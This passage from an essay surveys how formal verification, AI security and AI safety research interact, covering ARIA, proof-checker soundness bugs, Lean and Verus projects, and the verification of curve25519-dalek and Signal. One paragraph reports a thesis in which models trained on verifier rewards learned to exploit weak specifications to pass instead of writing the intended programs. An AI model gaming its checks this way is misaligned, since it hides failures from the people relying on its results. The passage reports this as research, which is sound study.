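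People who agree that AI will soon be powerful can still disagree about whether to hurry. Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as one reason for ARIA's move into cybersecurity, where results come faster. Chlipala worries that rushing would mean patching "rickety" old programs when AI could soon help people write better ones from scratch. His example is the control software of an old nuclear plant, whose original requirements nobody fully remembers. He would have AI redesign the whole plant to meet a simpler specification, that it produce electricity safely, rather than reconstruct the old requirements. That may be right in the long run, but the old plant has to be protected in the meantime.

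### Access to models and computers

Organisations with the best models can do things others can't. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. In May 2026, Tan still described Mythos Preview as unreleased.

Proof tools have the same problem. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that attempts to hack several targets with frontier models failed in January, but that later work with a frontier model for cybersecurity found confirmed soundness bugs in Rocq, Verus, Kani and Z3, though none in ACL2. Claude's library proofs are in Rocq, and FormalJudge depends on Z3. The bugs don't show that any of those proofs or verdicts is wrong, but researchers without such a model will find it much harder to look for more. The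 essay suggests paying bounties for soundness bugs and listing them in the public catalogue of security flaws, which would at least make the bugs more widely known.

The need for computing power also keeps the communities apart. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, an open-source AI prover, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs on its hardest problems. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to release, and Anthropic has published only part of its library proofs.

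### Does better proving make AI more dangerous?

Developers can train an AI prover on a proof checker's verdicts, so they could train frontier models on any new collection of specifications to prove, including those that safety researchers make.

Dalrymple welcomes this, and told ARIA in an interview that the programme would release its toolkit as open source so that frontier laboratories could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. Galois also wants shared benchmarks, partly to find out which kinds of proof need new training signals. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026) endorses an op-ed by Kathleen Fisher and Gopal Sarma, who want people to publish tests and training environments now so that the next models become better at defending computers in particular.

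In a thesis, Tan tested part of this idea by training a model on Dafny tasks, with the verifier's result as the reward. The model's success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this gain was unreliable because models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed vague and exploitable tasks and let the model revise its work after feedback. Training on the new set raised success from 9.7% to 31.1%. A proof checker may be harder to game than a set of tests, as Dalrymple argued, but a bad specification can still reward cheating. A safety group that publishes tasks with careless specifications could therefore teach models to look for loopholes.

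Dougherty endorsed the op-ed, but he has also argued against sharing everything. In late 2025, he discussed companies that want AI to build programs by searching through their structure instead of generating them as text. He had ideas for combining this method with large-scale machine learning but decided not to publish them. He feared that the companies were right about how powerful the method would be, wasn't convinced that defense would get most of the benefit, and didn't think the safety community or society was ready.

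His two positions are compatible because a task that rewards a model for securing a server is narrower than a general method for writing better programs. The skills still overlap, since a model that can prove a program never crashes can also use a failed proof to find a crash.

The dispute is partly about what would happen without ARIA's tasks. Dalrymple expected that general-purpose models would by default develop many of the skills he had planned to fund. If so, the tasks add little danger, but they also improve the models less than "win-win" suggests. Fisher and Sarma's argument avoids this problem, because it only requires the tasks to change which skills arrive first. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that promotes verification, had hoped that cheap formal methods would draw research away from risky general AI, but general-purpose models have themselves become the provers.

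Whether defenders use the results matters just as much. Dougherty assumes that progress in writing verified programs won't be applied to AI security without deliberate effort. If he's right and nobody makes that effort, the most certain effect of a new training task is a more capable model. Withholding therefore seems most reasonable for powerful general methods and least reasonable for tasks tied to particular software that somebody is about to harden.

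### Distrust of big promises

Some of the distance between the fields comes from overstated claims. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty writes that earlier position papers "caused problems" by presenting proof as more than one layer of protection among several. He prefers the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes and safety comes from stacking them. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may still misdescribe the world. He renamed his newsletter, formerly *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI), partly because the word "guarantee" doesn't bring the Swiss cheese model to mind.

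He has also given up on proofs about trained networks, and considers the compact proofs work "approximately a negative result" because it would take far too much computation for real language models. That is a fair assessment of the computation required, but it omits the work's contribution to testing explanations. Omohundro remains more ambitious, and once told Dougherty in an email that he would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace defense in layers. Hatfield-Dodds points to another gap, between the property people care about and the specification meant to ensure it.

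The distrust is mutual. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announces a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois, who complains that people often dismiss formal verification as too rigid or unscalable for frontier AI and settle for less rigorous methods. Dougherty imagines formal methods readers wondering "who are all you AI existential safety wackos".

### The future of mathematicians

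Mathematicians built much of the library that AI provers in Lean rely on, and the provers' success raises the question of how much work will be left for people. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, answered a letter about whether science would still be interesting to pursue. It treated the future of mathematics and the future of mathematicians as separate questions.

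The blog compared AI to an early-career graduate student who is good at searching the literature, formalising proofs and drafting papers. It quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was fairly safe because he had seen no language model come up with a genuinely new idea, but warned that this could change quickly. Hairer's view offers little reassurance to graduate students, who start out doing the kinds of work that the blog said AI could already do.

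If young mathematicians leave the field, fewer people will read definitions like those of the sporadic groups, which no proof checker can assess. Some could move into verification or safety, and the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman has joined OpenAI to work on AI safety. But *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that proofs about software security tend to be broad, shallow and full of specific assumptions, while mathematicians prove deep, general theorems from few axioms.

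### People and organisations in between

Dougherty thinks verification researchers need to see AI security as a source of users, and people in AI security need to learn what to ask for. A researcher in AI control, which tries to use AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted, once told him "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked if he could make sure SSH wasn't broken. A verification researcher can start work on a request like that, and a secure SSH boundary later appeared among ARIA's suggested targets.

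A few people have carried this kind of knowledge between institutions. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* interviews Fisher, who went from DARPA to the research organisation RAND and then to ARIA, and Byron Cook, who brought formal methods into Amazon Web Services (AWS). *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura divides his time between AWS and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), where he is chief architect. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit that builds a tool too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. The Lean FRO maintains Lean, repaired its kernel with some help from OpenAI, and now ships verified checkers. Although it isn't a safety organisation, it has probably done more for cooperation between the three fields than most organisations founded for that purpose,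 because all three use what it makes.

Atlas Computing has tried to connect the fields more directly. It started in October 2023 with nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs, to build prototypes based on Dalrymple's ideas. Its founder, Evan Miyazono, argued in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025) that AI could soon make up for the shortage of specialists. In *Atlas Computing updates* (2025), he announced a grant for tools that turn written descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* lists an award for a tool to write and check specifications for code.

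By November 2025 Atlas Computing had changed its strategy. Miyazono described a public list of neglected AI problems and the skills each would need, meant to help specialists start new organisations. He had also joined Convergent Research, and Atlas said his verification work made more sense at the scale of a focused research organisation. Atlas is also involved in CSLib, the Lean library for computer science. Atlas's effect is hard to measure because when it introduces people successfully, the results appear in their work rather than its own.

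Training programmes have multiplied. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* advertises part-time research projects that Atlas runs with Apart Research, a safety group. *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026) lists 14 mentors, whose subjects include working out what a program is supposed to do and attacking proof assistants. MATS, a well-known safety fellowship, now includes formal methods among its research areas, with a mentor from Google DeepMind (*Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*). These programmes take much less time than a PhD, but Chlipala doubts that their graduates can do comparable work.

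Meetings are even harder to judge by results. The Guaranteed Safe AI seminars give researchers from both sides a regular place to talk. Singh, the May speaker, is funded by both Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. The Symposium on AI Verification has met alongside CAV, a leading verification conference, and is associated with the neural network competition, which produces measurable results every year.

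The Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark works with, is verifying curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library written in Rust that Signal and the anonymity network Tor use. The library calculates with remainders after division by the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and stores each number in five 64-bit pieces. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, the code can take the part of a number above the lowest 255 bits, multiply it by 19 and add it to the rest without changing the remainder. For a smaller example, take p = 13, which is 2⁴ − 3. The number 20 is 16 + 4, and replacing the 16 with 3 gives 7, the remainder when 20 is divided by 13.

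Code like this is fast but hard to check by eye. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) shows a Lean specification for one such function, which requires the output to have the same remainder as the input and each of the five pieces to stay below a limit. People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and people check that the proofs are readable enough to maintain.

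The project has two versions. One, dalek-lite, adds specifications and proofs to the Rust code with Verus, and the other translates the code into Lean. According to Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, the Lean version covers a chosen subset of functions and also aims to find faster and cheaper ways to do such work. The Verus and Lean tools record their results in incompatible formats, so the foundation built software that combines them and lists every unproved step and assumption. Although the project's purpose is to secure software, Tan has also turned the Lean work into a benchmark, Dalek-Bench, that laboratories could use to improve their models. Early results on it were weak.

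The foundation's larger project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's protocols and code separately, then prove that the two match. Tegmark's slides list 16 collaborators from universities, Google, Microsoft, Galois, RAND, Atlas and elsewhere. Runtime Verification also plans to take part, according to its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. In April the foundation was still asking visitors to help fill in missing specifications and proofs. Google DeepMind's agents have since proved security properties of the Signal app's compiled code, but only for one-to-one messages.
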